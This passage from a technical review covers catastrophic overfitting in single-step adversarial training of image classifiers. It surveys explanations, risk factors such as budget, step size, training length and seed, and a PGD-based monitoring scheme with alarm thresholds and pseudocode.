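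He et al. call this self-fitting, because the network learns to recognise information that its own gradient has put into the image. This is similar to the label leaking that Kurakin et al. saw on ImageNet. When He et al. gradually lengthened the step on a sample image, the probability of the label used in the attack first fell, then rose again near the full budget. The margin example follows the same pattern, and this result suggests why the margin recovers at the far end. A short step carries enough of the perturbation to do harm but too little for the network to recognise.

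Much of this recognition can depend on very few weights. In a collapsed ResNet-18, He and colleagues removed the one of 64 first-layer channels whose output varied most. FGSM accuracy fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy rose slightly from 75.9% to 76.3%. Removing the equivalent channel from a healthy network changed FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points. PGD accuracy stayed near zero in the collapsed network, so the channel explains the inflated FGSM score but not the missing robustness. When training continued without the channel, robustness returned for some epochs.

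Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer for any image that contains it. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class. To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a training penalty for perturbations that resembled their class average. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM ended training with 21.0% accuracy under PGD-50 with the penalty and 0.0% without it.

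Zhao and colleagues' other measurements fit the trigger explanation less well. If perturbations act as class triggers, they should differ clearly from class to class, but after the collapse the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in FGSM-MEP, one of the two methods they studied, the triggers are only a small part of the perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. The random-label test is better evidence that the network reads the label, because it changes the label while keeping the photograph fixed and does not require images of a class to share a pattern.

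### Weights that drift

Pan asks why training does not correct the problem once it begins. At twelve checkpoints around the collapse of a plain FGSM run, Pan interpolated linearly from the running average of the weights, which stayed robust, to the current weights. Pan recomputed the attack at each point along the line.

The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines drawn after the collapse, however, moving along the line removed 69–77% of the robustness under PGD-10, and the steep part of the drop began 60–80% of the way along. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the average. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so gradient descent has almost no tendency to bring them back.

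The heavy label smoothing in Pan's runs may make the objective look flatter than it would with ordinary labels. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class only part of the probability, so the loss stays well above zero even for a perfect classifier, and any improvement is a smaller percentage of the total. With ordinary labels, a jump in FGSM accuracy as large as the one Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded would probably lower the training loss clearly. The loss would not rise and give a warning in either case.

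The theory behind the drift is also informal. It assumes that the weights wander without a persistent push in one direction. Pan says this assumption fails for plain FGSM, the method used for the measurements above, and fits Pan's own modified training method better. The flat path was measured in a small number of runs, but it is less certain that random wandering explains how the weights followed it.

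*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) describes a more abrupt process. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel whose gradient is just above zero moves as far as any other, and it moves the opposite way if the gradient falls just below zero. Adversarial training produces many gradient values near zero. Small changes in the weights can then flip the direction of many pixels, which, the paper argues, can cause sudden large weight updates.

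In one study, the weights of three convolution kernels jumped and the perturbations of a fixed batch changed sharply in the same epoch that robustness collapsed. The study's remedy is to leave the pixels with the smallest gradients out of the attack step. On CIFAR-100, random-start FGSM with a step of 10/255 ended training with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50, and the remedy raised this to 25.1%. But reducing the step to 8/255 without the remedy gave 23.8%, so most of the gain does not depend on treating small gradients differently. The timing also doesn't show whether the jump in the weights caused the collapse or resulted from it.

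### Which accounts fit together

Several of these accounts could describe successive stages of one process. Features in the data would first lead the network to develop a more curved loss. The curvature would create dips that the full step jumps over, the network would learn to read the label from the perturbation, and the training loss would do little to reverse these changes. No experiment described here followed all of these stages in a single run, so the order is an inference.

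Researchers disagree about what the perturbation contains after a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call it meaningless because it no longer lines up with the added patterns, even though the network relies on them. He and colleagues reply that a meaningless perturbation could not explain why collapsed networks have low clean accuracy at large budgets. Their random-label result is also hard to explain unless the perturbation carries label information. A perturbation may look like noise to a researcher but still carry a signal the network can use. The amount of signal also seems to vary. One collapsed CIFAR-10 model of Zhao and colleagues did slightly worse on FGSM images than on clean ones, so the perturbation may have given it little help.

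Researchers also disagree about whether anything pulls the network towards collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the network gains accuracy by taking a shortcut, while Pan finds no gain in the training objective. Repeating Pan's straight-line measurement without label smoothing would help settle this. Golgooni and colleagues measured large weight changes, but these do not by themselves contradict Pan's finding, because weights can move a long way without changing the loss much.

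The loss of robustness may be spread over the whole network, even if only a few weights decode the label. Pan took a collapsed network and restored the healthy values of the 20% that had changed most. Validation accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This is consistent with the single channel found by He and colleagues, because removing that channel destroyed the high FGSM accuracy but left PGD accuracy near zero.

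A remedy's success is weak evidence for one cause over another. Teymourian and colleagues group existing remedies by strategy, including added randomness and step sizes that adapt during training. If a collapse needs several conditions at once, removing any one of them will prevent it, regardless of which came first.

### What each account suggests measuring

Each account points to a different quantity to watch during training.

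| Account | What to measure | Reading that suggests a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distortion | Accuracy at several fractions of the FGSM step | A partial step fools the network more often than the full step |
| Single filter | Gradient alignment | A sudden fall towards zero |
| Easy features | Curvature of the loss around training images | A steep rise that does not level off |
| Self-fitting | Answers to FGSM run with random labels | The network gives the random label on well over 10% of CIFAR-10 images |
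| Backdoor trigger | Weights far from the average of their layer | Outliers that a healthy model lacks |
| Weight drift | PGD accuracy of the current and the averaged weights | The current weights lose accuracy while the averaged ones keep it |

The partial-step test takes little compute, because after one gradient computation each extra point along the step needs only a forward pass. It works for FGSM but would miss the collapse that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found with DeepFool, where larger steps remained more harmful than smaller ones. The random-label test can also miss a collapse if the network has lost its robustness without learning to infer the label from the perturbation.

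A drop in PGD accuracy is the sign of catastrophic overfitting that depends least on which explanation is right, since every explanation has to account for that drop. But PGD accuracy can stay high after robustness is lost if the loss is extremely curved. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with added patterns, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found collapsed models that AutoAttack could fool but PGD could not.

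## Which training runs are at risk

The risk of catastrophic overfitting depends largely on settings chosen before training. The perturbation budget matters most, but no single threshold applies to every run. An attack that works throughout a 30-epoch run can fail in a 200-epoch run on the same images.

### Perturbation budget and dataset

Larger budgets should be riskier because FGSM then relies on the gradient further from the image where it was computed. The risk did rise with the budget on CIFAR-10, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 for 30 epochs at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255, five times each. Plain FGSM worked up to about 6/255, compared with 9/255 for random-start FGSM.

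They ran the same comparison on SVHN, a set of house number photos, and trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 at the end of training. "Free" is the method of Shafahi and colleagues.

| Dataset and budget | Plain FGSM | Random-start FGSM | Free | Two-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0% | 45.1% | 45.9% | 48.4% | 50.0% |
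| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 33.2% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 52.1% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 14.3% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | – | – | – |

On SVHN, the methods performed about equally well only up to a budget of 4/255. Random-start FGSM failed at 8/255, although it works at that budget on CIFAR-10. The collapsed SVHN models had a clean accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 91.9% for the models trained with ten-step PGD.

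The ImageNet results reverse the usual order. At 6/255, random-start FGSM collapsed around epoch 3, while plain FGSM stayed robust to the end. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not repeat these runs with other seeds, so the reversal may be chance. The difference in gradient step length, 7.5/255 with the random start and 6/255 without it, may also explain it. At 2/255 and 4/255, neither method collapsed, and Wong and colleagues also trained robust ImageNet models with random-start FGSM at both budgets.

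The perturbation budget alone is a poor guide to risk across datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76/255. Random-start FGSM still reached 88.8% robust accuracy, compared with 89.9% for PGD training.

Settings tuned on one dataset can also fail on another. NuAT is a single-step method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. In Pan and Yao's tests, it scored 50.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, among the best of the fast methods, but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Pan found a likely reason while developing a method with a similar penalty. With the penalty strength that suited CIFAR-10, that method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 11.2%, and cutting the strength to a quarter raised it to 26.6%.

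Harder data does not always lead to more collapses. Pan's method collapsed in half of its unprotected CIFAR-10 runs. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, after Pan adjusted the penalty, robustness never fell far enough to trigger the method's safeguard.

### Step size

Wong and colleagues varied the step of random-start FGSM from 1/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with the budget fixed at 8/255 and three runs at each setting. Robust accuracy rose with the step until 10/255. Above 11/255 it was 0%. Their main results include three of these settings:

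| Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The best step size is therefore very close to the step sizes that fail. Anyone who tunes it for the highest robust accuracy will end up near this limit, where a small change elsewhere in the set-up may cause a collapse.

With a step of 16/255, twice the budget, clipping leaves every pixel changed by exactly 8 levels, as in plain FGSM. The random start then affects only the point where the attack computes the gradient.

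Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested step sizes in 200-epoch runs. Random-start FGSM collapsed when the step was longer than 8/255, whether the budget was 8/255 or 16/255. When they set the step equal to the budget and raised the two together, collapses also began above 8/255.

The 30-epoch experiments fit a similar rule with a higher limit. Wong and colleagues saw failures with steps above 11/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the step to 1.25 times the budget. As the budget increased, training last succeeded with a step of about 11/255 and first failed with a step of 12.5/255. For random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10, the length of the step in pixel levels seems to predict collapse better than its ratio to the budget. This pattern comes from only a few experiments with one type of network, and it does not cover plain FGSM, which fails at shorter steps.

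Shortening the step trains the network on weaker perturbations than it will face in testing, and it does not always make training steadier. In an MNIST experiment with ten seeds per setting, Wong and colleagues got 86.2% robust accuracy with a step equal to the budget and 72.9% with half that step. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.75 points with the full step and 10.4 with the half step.

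Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that leaving out the clipping also helped. Without it, random-start FGSM worked up to a budget of 11/255 instead of 8/255, and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.6% to 47.6%.

### Training length and learning rate

Wong and colleagues used a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero by the end of training. With this schedule, 30 epochs of training with random-start FGSM, at a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, did not lead to catastrophic overfitting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. With this longer schedule, training with the same attack did lead to catastrophic overfitting, and the highest safe budget for plain FGSM was 5/255 instead of 6/255.

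Training length, schedule and batch size all changed in these comparisons, so they do not isolate the effect of length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a cyclic schedule can act as implicit early stopping, because in a short run the learning rate falls towards zero before the network has time to collapse. They say this may explain why two-step PGD worked for them at 8/255 although another group had seen it collapse.

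*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a late collapse on CIFAR-10 in training at 8/255 for 200 epochs, with three runs per method. Plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 30 and random-start FGSM around epoch 180, so stopping the random-start runs at epoch 150 would have missed the collapse. The final plain FGSM models had 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and 88.5% clean accuracy, while the random-start models had 0.32% and 90.3%.

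Plain FGSM at 8/255 tends to collapse early. The collapses described so far came between epochs 13 and 30, and Pan's three seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The timing is much less predictable for random-start FGSM. Kim and colleagues' run first collapsed at epoch 22, long before the runs of Xie and colleagues did. A short trial can therefore reveal a problem with plain FGSM, but it is little help in predicting whether a long run with a random start will collapse.

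Longer training also caused collapses on MNIST when Xie and colleagues used the same network as Wong and colleagues. After 50 epochs, the network trained with random-start FGSM had 11.2% accuracy under forty-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 92.5% for the network trained with PGD. Fast training that has worked on a dataset may still fail in a longer run.

Evidence is mixed on whether remedies keep working through long runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs at 8/255 with GradAlign, their method that penalizes low gradient alignment. Xie and colleagues also trained with GradAlign for 200 epochs, but their models ended at 32.5% robust accuracy, which is well above zero but about 15 points below PGD training. The strength of the penalty also matters. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set it too low at 16/255, some runs succeeded and others collapsed.

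### Training attack

A second step reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Two-step PGD was stable on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but at 16/255 its robust accuracy averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14.0 points. A spread larger than the mean suggests that only some of the five runs collapsed. Results on SVHN at 12/255 look similar, with a mean of 14.3% and a standard deviation of 13.3 points. Ten-step PGD stayed robust in both settings. More steps help only if each is short, since He and colleagues found collapses in PGD training with steps of 12/255 or longer.

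The free method is also safe only at moderate perturbation budgets. In Xie and colleagues' 200-epoch comparison at 8/255, it avoided catastrophic overfitting and finished with 46.1% robust accuracy. At 16/255, all five of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's free-trained CIFAR-10 models finished with 0.0% robust accuracy.

On SVHN at 12/255, free training failed in another way. All five models became constant classifiers, which give the same answer for every image. Their accuracy was 18.5% with or without an attack because 18.5% of the test images belong to the class they always chose. In catastrophic overfitting on SVHN, clean accuracy stays around 90% or higher, so the two failures are easy to tell apart.

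Training with one step of DeepFool can collapse more slowly. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run at 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. A detection rule based on a 30-point drop in one epoch could miss such a decline. Training with the same attack did not collapse at 6/255. With a random start, it did not collapse even at 16/255, although the resulting robustness was lower than it could have been.

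### Network and distance measure

Both small and large networks can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network collapsed around epoch 6 at a budget of 10/255, and their ResNet-50 collapsed on ImageNet. No experiment described here varies network size with the data and budget fixed, so it isn't clear whether larger networks collapse sooner.

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked at where in the network the damage occurs. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255, then added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and measured how much the loss changed. Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive to this noise than the later ones. During the collapse, the early layers became sensitive first, and afterwards they were the most sensitive.

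Lin and colleagues then removed the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network. FGSM accuracy fell by 22 points, while PGD accuracy rose to only 2.65%. Removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect. Every convolutional network has early layers, so these results are no reason to expect that adding later layers would prevent a collapse.

The thresholds in this section apply only to convolutional networks and to budgets that limit the change to each pixel separately. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, so an attacker can change one pixel a lot by changing others less. An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels the attacker may change. A value such as 8/255 therefore has a different meaning under ℓ2 and none under ℓ0. Anyone using one of these measures, or another type of network such as a transformer, should treat the first runs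 as high-risk, whatever the budget.

### Random seed

Two runs with identical settings can end differently because they start from different weights and process the images in a different order. This matters most near the limit of what a method can handle, since every run succeeds well below that limit and fails well above it.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, published in April 2026, random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 scored 43.09% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three seeds. Two runs at about 46% and one at about 37%, which would be close to plain FGSM's score, would produce these figures, but so would other combinations. Because the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, a run that collapses late can still score well, and the spread does not show how many runs collapsed.

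Without its safeguard, Pan's method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. The other two models averaged 50.67% under AutoAttack, higher than any other fast method in the benchmark, but the average over all four was 29.1%. Someone who trained only one model, and got one that did not collapse, could have concluded that the method was strong and reliable.

With the safeguard, which resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops, none of four runs collapsed. A short calculation gives the highest collapse rate that is still compatible with this result. If each run collapses independently with probability p, the probability that none of four collapses is

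(1 − p)⁴

The upper limit at one-sided 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four successful runs are therefore too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%, though they don't show that the true rate is likely to be that high. Pan gives the same figure and relies more on the fact that robustness in healthy runs never fell far enough to trigger the safeguard.

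If n runs finish without a collapse, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of collapse is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 95% after one run and 26% after ten, and it takes 29 runs to bring it below 10%. The runs must share the same settings, so the count restarts if the budget or the number of epochs changes. Even with the same seed, a run may give a different result if the trainer adds measurements, as happened in Pan's experiments.

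### Risk factors

The table lists settings where training stayed stable (left) and settings where it collapsed (right). A single match on the right is reason enough to watch a run closely, but a match on the left is reassuring only if the other settings are similar too.

| Factor | Held up | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on CIFAR-10, 30 epochs | Plain FGSM up to 6/255; random-start FGSM up to 9/255 | Both methods at 10/255 and above |
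| Budget on other data | SVHN up to 4/255; ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255 | SVHN at 8/255; ImageNet at 6/255 with a random start |
| Step of random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 | Up to about 11/255 in 30 epochs; up to 8/255 in 200 epochs | Longer steps |
| Training length at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Random-start FGSM for 30 epochs with a cyclic learning rate | Random-start FGSM in 200-epoch runs, as late as epoch 180 |
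| Training attack on CIFAR-10 | Ten-step PGD with short steps; two-step PGD and free training at 8/255 | One-step DeepFool at 8/255; two-step PGD and free training at 16/255 |
| Network | No size known to be safe | Networks from four filters to ResNet-50 |
| Seed | Many runs with identical settings and similar results | Two of four runs of Pan's method without its safeguard |

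## Monitoring a run with a multi-step attack

Attacking the current model with several small steps reveals a collapse. To monitor a run, the trainer repeats this attack at regular intervals and compares the results. They have to choose the images, the attack and the interval first, and then an alarm rule that suits them.

### Two checks and what they cost

Wong and colleagues proposed the simplest check when they named the problem. At the end of each epoch, they run five-step PGD from a single starting point on one minibatch of 128 training images. A sudden drop in accuracy means the run has collapsed. With plain FGSM training, the models they saved before the drop had 38.9% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 0.00% for models from full-length runs.

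Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark includes a larger check that runs PGD-10 on held-out images, using 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The benchmark uses the results to choose a checkpoint, and Pan uses the per-epoch results to monitor the run.

An epoch of FGSM training takes two forward-backward passes per training image. A PGD check takes one pass per step for each image it attacks, plus a final forward pass that adds little. With n attacked images, K steps and N training images, the cost of a check as a share of an epoch is therefore about

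n × K / (2 × N)

With 49,000 training images, the minibatch check takes 128 × 5 / 98,000, or 0.7%, of the compute for an epoch. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images takes 10%. Even the larger check adds much less compute than switching to PGD-10 training.

A check also has a sampling error, because another set of images would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

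√( p × (1 − p) / n )

At 45% accuracy, this is 4.4 points for 128 images and 1.6 points for 1,000.

| Check | Cost as a share of training | Standard error at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step PGD, 128 images, every epoch | 0.7% | 4.4 points |
| PGD-10, 128 images, every epoch | 1.3% | 4.4 points |
| PGD-10, 128 images, every 100 batches | 5% | 4.4 points |
| PGD-10, 1,000 images, every epoch | 10% | 1.6 points |
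| PGD-10, 128 images, every 20 batches | 25% | 4.4 points |
| PGD-50-10, 1,000 images, every epoch | 510% | 1.6 points |

The minibatch check can detect a complete collapse, because a fall from 45% to zero is about ten times the check's standard error, but it is too imprecise to detect the start of one, when accuracy may have dropped by only ten points.

### Choosing the images

Running the multi-step attack on training images is enough to detect catastrophic overfitting, because a collapsed network loses its robustness on them too. This avoids holding out any data, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used PGD accuracy on training images to pick a model from before the collapse.

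Accuracy under attack on training images is a poor guide to how robust the model is on new ones. In 200-epoch runs, Kim and colleagues found that networks trained with multi-step attacks reached nearly 100% accuracy under seven-step PGD on their training batches. No CIFAR-10 model in Pan and Yao's benchmark gets more than 57% under PGD-10 on test images. A monitor that uses only training images would therefore miss robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on new images while it keeps rising on the training set.

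Measuring accuracy on held-out images can reveal both kinds of failure, and the trainer can use the same measurements to choose a checkpoint. Setting aside 1,000 images takes 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. This check can still miss a collapse, since one of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on its validation images to the end. The held-out images should not come from the test set, because a trainer who picks a checkpoint by its test accuracy can no longer get an unbiased final measurement from the same images.

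The monitor should attack the same images every time. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 45% for 20 epochs, and each check uses 128 new images. The highest of the 20 readings will average about 53% by chance alone, so a reading of 45% will look like a fall of eight points. With 1,000 new images per check, the highest reading will still average about 48%.

With a fixed set, most of this error cancels out, because an image that is easy to attack in one epoch is usually easy to attack in the next. Pan found that largely the same images are hard to classify under attack even across healthy models trained with different methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The attack's random starting points should also stay fixed.

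### Choosing the attack

If the monitoring attack is too weak, robustness can appear to improve during a collapse. Pan attacked a collapsing FGSM-trained network with three PGD steps of 2/255, and accuracy under this attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 accuracy was falling towards zero. The main reason is gradient masking, but the small steps may also contribute, since three of them move a pixel at most 6/255 from its original value, which is less than the 8/255 budget.

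It is unclear how many steps are enough. Five worked for Wong and colleagues and seven for Kim and colleagues, but neither group compared different numbers of steps on the same collapse. For a perturbation budget of 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 are a sensible minimum because the attack can then cross the allowed range and change direction. Ten steps take only twice as much compute as five.

A large, sudden rise in accuracy under the probe is also a warning sign. Robust accuracy can climb quickly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, but a jump of tens of points at any other time more likely means the probe has stopped working.

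Even PGD-10 can miss a collapse. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, three CIFAR-10 models trained with ELLE, a single-step method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 50.7% under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3. With only three runs, these figures imply that every model scored at least 46% under PGD-10 and at least one scored below 18% under AutoAttack. PGD-50 would have missed the collapse too, since the same calculation shows that every model scored at least 37% under it. A multi-step attack can therefore reveal a collapse, but a high score under it does not prove that a model is robust.

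Three details of the set-up also affect the result:

- **Numerical precision.** Fast training often uses 16-bit numbers to save time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion train this way but always evaluate in 32-bit precision, because rounding errors in the gradient can weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is.
- **Which weights to attack.** The monitor should attack the current weights, because their running average can hide a collapse for a long time. Pan examined 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of them and did not collapse within the 100 epochs in the other seven.
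- **Random numbers.** A separate random number generator keeps the monitor from changing the rest of the run and makes it possible to compare runs with and without monitoring.

### Choosing the interval

Checking once per epoch is frequent enough to detect a lasting collapse. The trainer saves a checkpoint with each end-of-epoch check, so a collapse that is detected promptly wastes little more than one epoch of work. That is about 1% of a 100-epoch run but nearly 7% of a 15-epoch run, where checking every 100 batches may be worth the extra computation.

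Checks at this interval will miss short collapses. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* compares two 30-epoch runs of random-start FGSM. Measurements once per epoch showed a collapse around epoch 26 in one run and none in the other. But measurements every ten batches over the last five epochs showed that the second run had also suddenly lost robustness, then recovered within a few batches.

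Such a dip does no lasting harm unless training ends during it. The trainer can rule this out by running the check on the exact weights they intend to keep.

The same paper introduces a method that measures accuracy on a random validation batch every 20 training batches. If accuracy is more than ten points below the previous reading, the method trains on PGD examples until the next check. If each validation batch has 128 images, the difference between two readings has a standard error of 6.2 points, even if the model has not changed. A drop of more than ten points will then occur by chance in about 5% of checks, or roughly once per epoch. These false alarms do little harm when the response is automatic, because each one only slows training for 20 batches. They would be too frequent for a person who has to stop and inspect the run at every alarm.

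Monitoring should continue until the last epoch, because a run may be at risk even in its final stage, when the accuracy curves look settled. The paper also reports 25 runs of random-start FGSM with different seeds, each planned for 100 epochs, all of which collapsed before epoch 70. *Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, the guide to Wong, Rice and Kolter's published code (2019), lists long training with very small learning rates as one cause of failure.

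### Setting the alarm

The simplest alarm compares each accuracy reading with the one before, but it can miss a collapse if the checks are close together. If accuracy falls steadily by 40 points over 75 batches, it drops by about 11 points every 20 batches, barely enough to trigger an alarm set at 10 points. With checks every 10 batches, the alarm would probably not go off.

Pan instead compares each reading with the best one so far. If pₜ is the PGD-10 accuracy after epoch t, the shortfall is

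gₜ = max(p₁, …, pₜ) − pₜ

and the alarm goes off when gₜ is greater than a threshold θ. A fall then counts in full, however many checks it is spread over.

Pan chose the threshold by comparing healthy and collapsing runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, the shortfall never exceeded 6.5 points. In the first abnormal epoch of every collapse Pan observed, it was at least 9.6 points. Any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups, and Pan chose 8, close to the middle.

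Pan also tried other thresholds in runs where each alarm reset the weights to their running average:

| Threshold | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 2 to 5 unnecessary alarms per run; final AutoAttack accuracy of 49.9–50.5% |
| 5 points | Final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.4–50.7% |
| 8 points | Final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.2–50.6% |
| 10 points | Alarm one epoch late in the one run tested; final accuracy of 7.9% |
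| 12 points | One of two runs saved; the other ended at 7.8% |

Setting the threshold slightly too low therefore did little damage, but setting it slightly too high could ruin a run. The run at 10 points shows this especially clearly because it used the same seed as one of the runs at 8 points, and the two were identical until the 8-point threshold triggered an alarm.

However, the gap between 6.5 and 9.6 is narrow, and Pan chose the threshold after seeing the runs that define it. A new set of runs could easily include a 7-point drop in a healthy run or at the start of a collapse. The numbers also come from CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with a fixed set of 1,000 validation images.

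Robust accuracy is lower on harder data, so a collapse can reduce it by fewer points. An eight-point threshold is about 15% of the 55% PGD-10 accuracy that Pan's CIFAR-10 models reach. The same share would be about 5 points on CIFAR-100, where good fast methods score around 32%, and 4 points on Tiny ImageNet, where they score around 26%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* similarly lowers its threshold from 10 points to 5 for CIFAR-100.

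Pan's results suggest that lower thresholds are practical on these datasets. In one run on each dataset, a threshold of 5 points caused no alarms, and a threshold of 3 caused two on CIFAR-100 and none on Tiny ImageNet. Pan kept the threshold at 8 in the main runs on both datasets, but none of those runs collapsed, so they do not show whether 8 is low enough to detect a collapse.

The sampling error does not shrink in proportion to accuracy. At 26% accuracy it is still 1.4 points for 1,000 images, which is large compared with a 4-point threshold. Using 2,000 images, as Pan and Yao do for Tiny ImageNet, reduces the error to 1.0 points.

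The minibatch check needs a much higher threshold if it uses new images each time. A threshold of about 25 points would make false alarms from sampling error rare over 100 epochs, and a fall from 45% to near zero would still exceed it easily.

The learning rate schedule probably matters as well, since larger weight updates make accuracy vary more between epochs. The best way to set the threshold is to find the largest shortfall in logs from earlier healthy runs with the same settings and add a point or two. Without such logs, 15% of the best reading so far is a reasonable starting threshold, provided that the trainer responds to an alarm by first running a stronger attack on the same weights. Running PGD-50 once on 1,000 images takes about half an epoch of computation, far less than a ruined run.

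Because the alarm adds up the shortfall over time, it also detects slow declines, such as the DeepFool collapse that took about 30 epochs. But a gradual decline from robust overfitting can also trigger it, so the trainer needs a second measurement to distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting.

### FGSM accuracy as confirmation

The gap between FGSM accuracy and PGD accuracy is a useful second measurement, and measuring it on 1,000 images adds only 1% to the compute for an epoch. In a collapse, FGSM accuracy rises while PGD accuracy falls. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw FGSM accuracy jump on both training and test images, so the comparison works with either set.

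The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is also a better sign of catastrophic overfitting than FGSM accuracy exceeding clean accuracy. In the collapsed CIFAR-10 model of Zhao and colleagues, FGSM accuracy did not exceed clean accuracy, but it was 77 points higher than PGD-50 accuracy.

Epoch-by-epoch logs do not reliably show the gap widening before robustness disappears. Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run had a gap of only 3.4 points just before it collapsed. An alarm set at 10 points would go off in some healthy runs, and one set at 20 would usually go off only after the collapse had begun.

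Other statistics from the same logs are little better at predicting a collapse. Pan tested whether PGD accuracy became more variable, or more strongly correlated from one epoch to the next, before a collapse. These signs appeared in only 3 of 11 collapsed benchmark runs. The angle between the FGSM and PGD directions changes a few hundred batches before a collapse, but detecting this requires measurements within the epoch.

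A large gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy can expose a collapse that PGD accuracy alone would miss. One of Pan's collapsed checkpoints had a validation PGD-10 accuracy of 43.2%, which would be normal for a healthy FGSM-trained model, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 7.5%. Its FGSM accuracy was 74.0%, so the gap was 31 points, twice that of healthy runs. The monitor should report a large gap even when PGD accuracy is normal.

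Comparing FGSM and PGD accuracy reveals catastrophic overfitting only if the PGD attack is strong enough. When accuracy under Pan's three-step attack was 86%, FGSM accuracy was rising too, so comparing the two would have given little sign of overfitting.

### The monitor in pseudocode

The version below is for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The shortfall threshold is Pan's. The gap threshold of 20 points is a judgement call, set somewhat above the 15 points seen in healthy runs.

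```
before training:
    set aside 1,000 images and never train on them
    draw one random starting point per image and save it
    best = 0

after each epoch:
    take the current weights, in evaluation mode, 32-bit precision
    pgd  = accuracy under PGD-10, steps of 2/255, saved starts
    fgsm = accuracy under FGSM on the same images
    best = max(best, pgd)
    shortfall = best - pgd
    gap = fgsm - pgd

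    if shortfall > 8 and gap > 20:  report "collapse"
    else if shortfall > 8:          report "decline, cause unknown"
    else if gap > 20:               report "possible masking"

    save the weights and all readings
```

Evaluation mode keeps the attacked images from changing the running averages that many networks use to normalise their inputs. Either of the last two reports is a reason to run a stronger attack before training continues. Saving the weights every time lets the user decide after an alarm whether to stop, go back or retrain.

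Here is the monitor's output for an invented run:

| Epoch | FGSM | PGD-10 | Best so far | Shortfall | Gap | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 52.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 0.0 | 8.1 | – |
| 22 | 54.6% | 40.2% | 44.0% | 3.8 | 14.4 | – |
| 23 | 53.0% | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0.0 | 7.9 | – |
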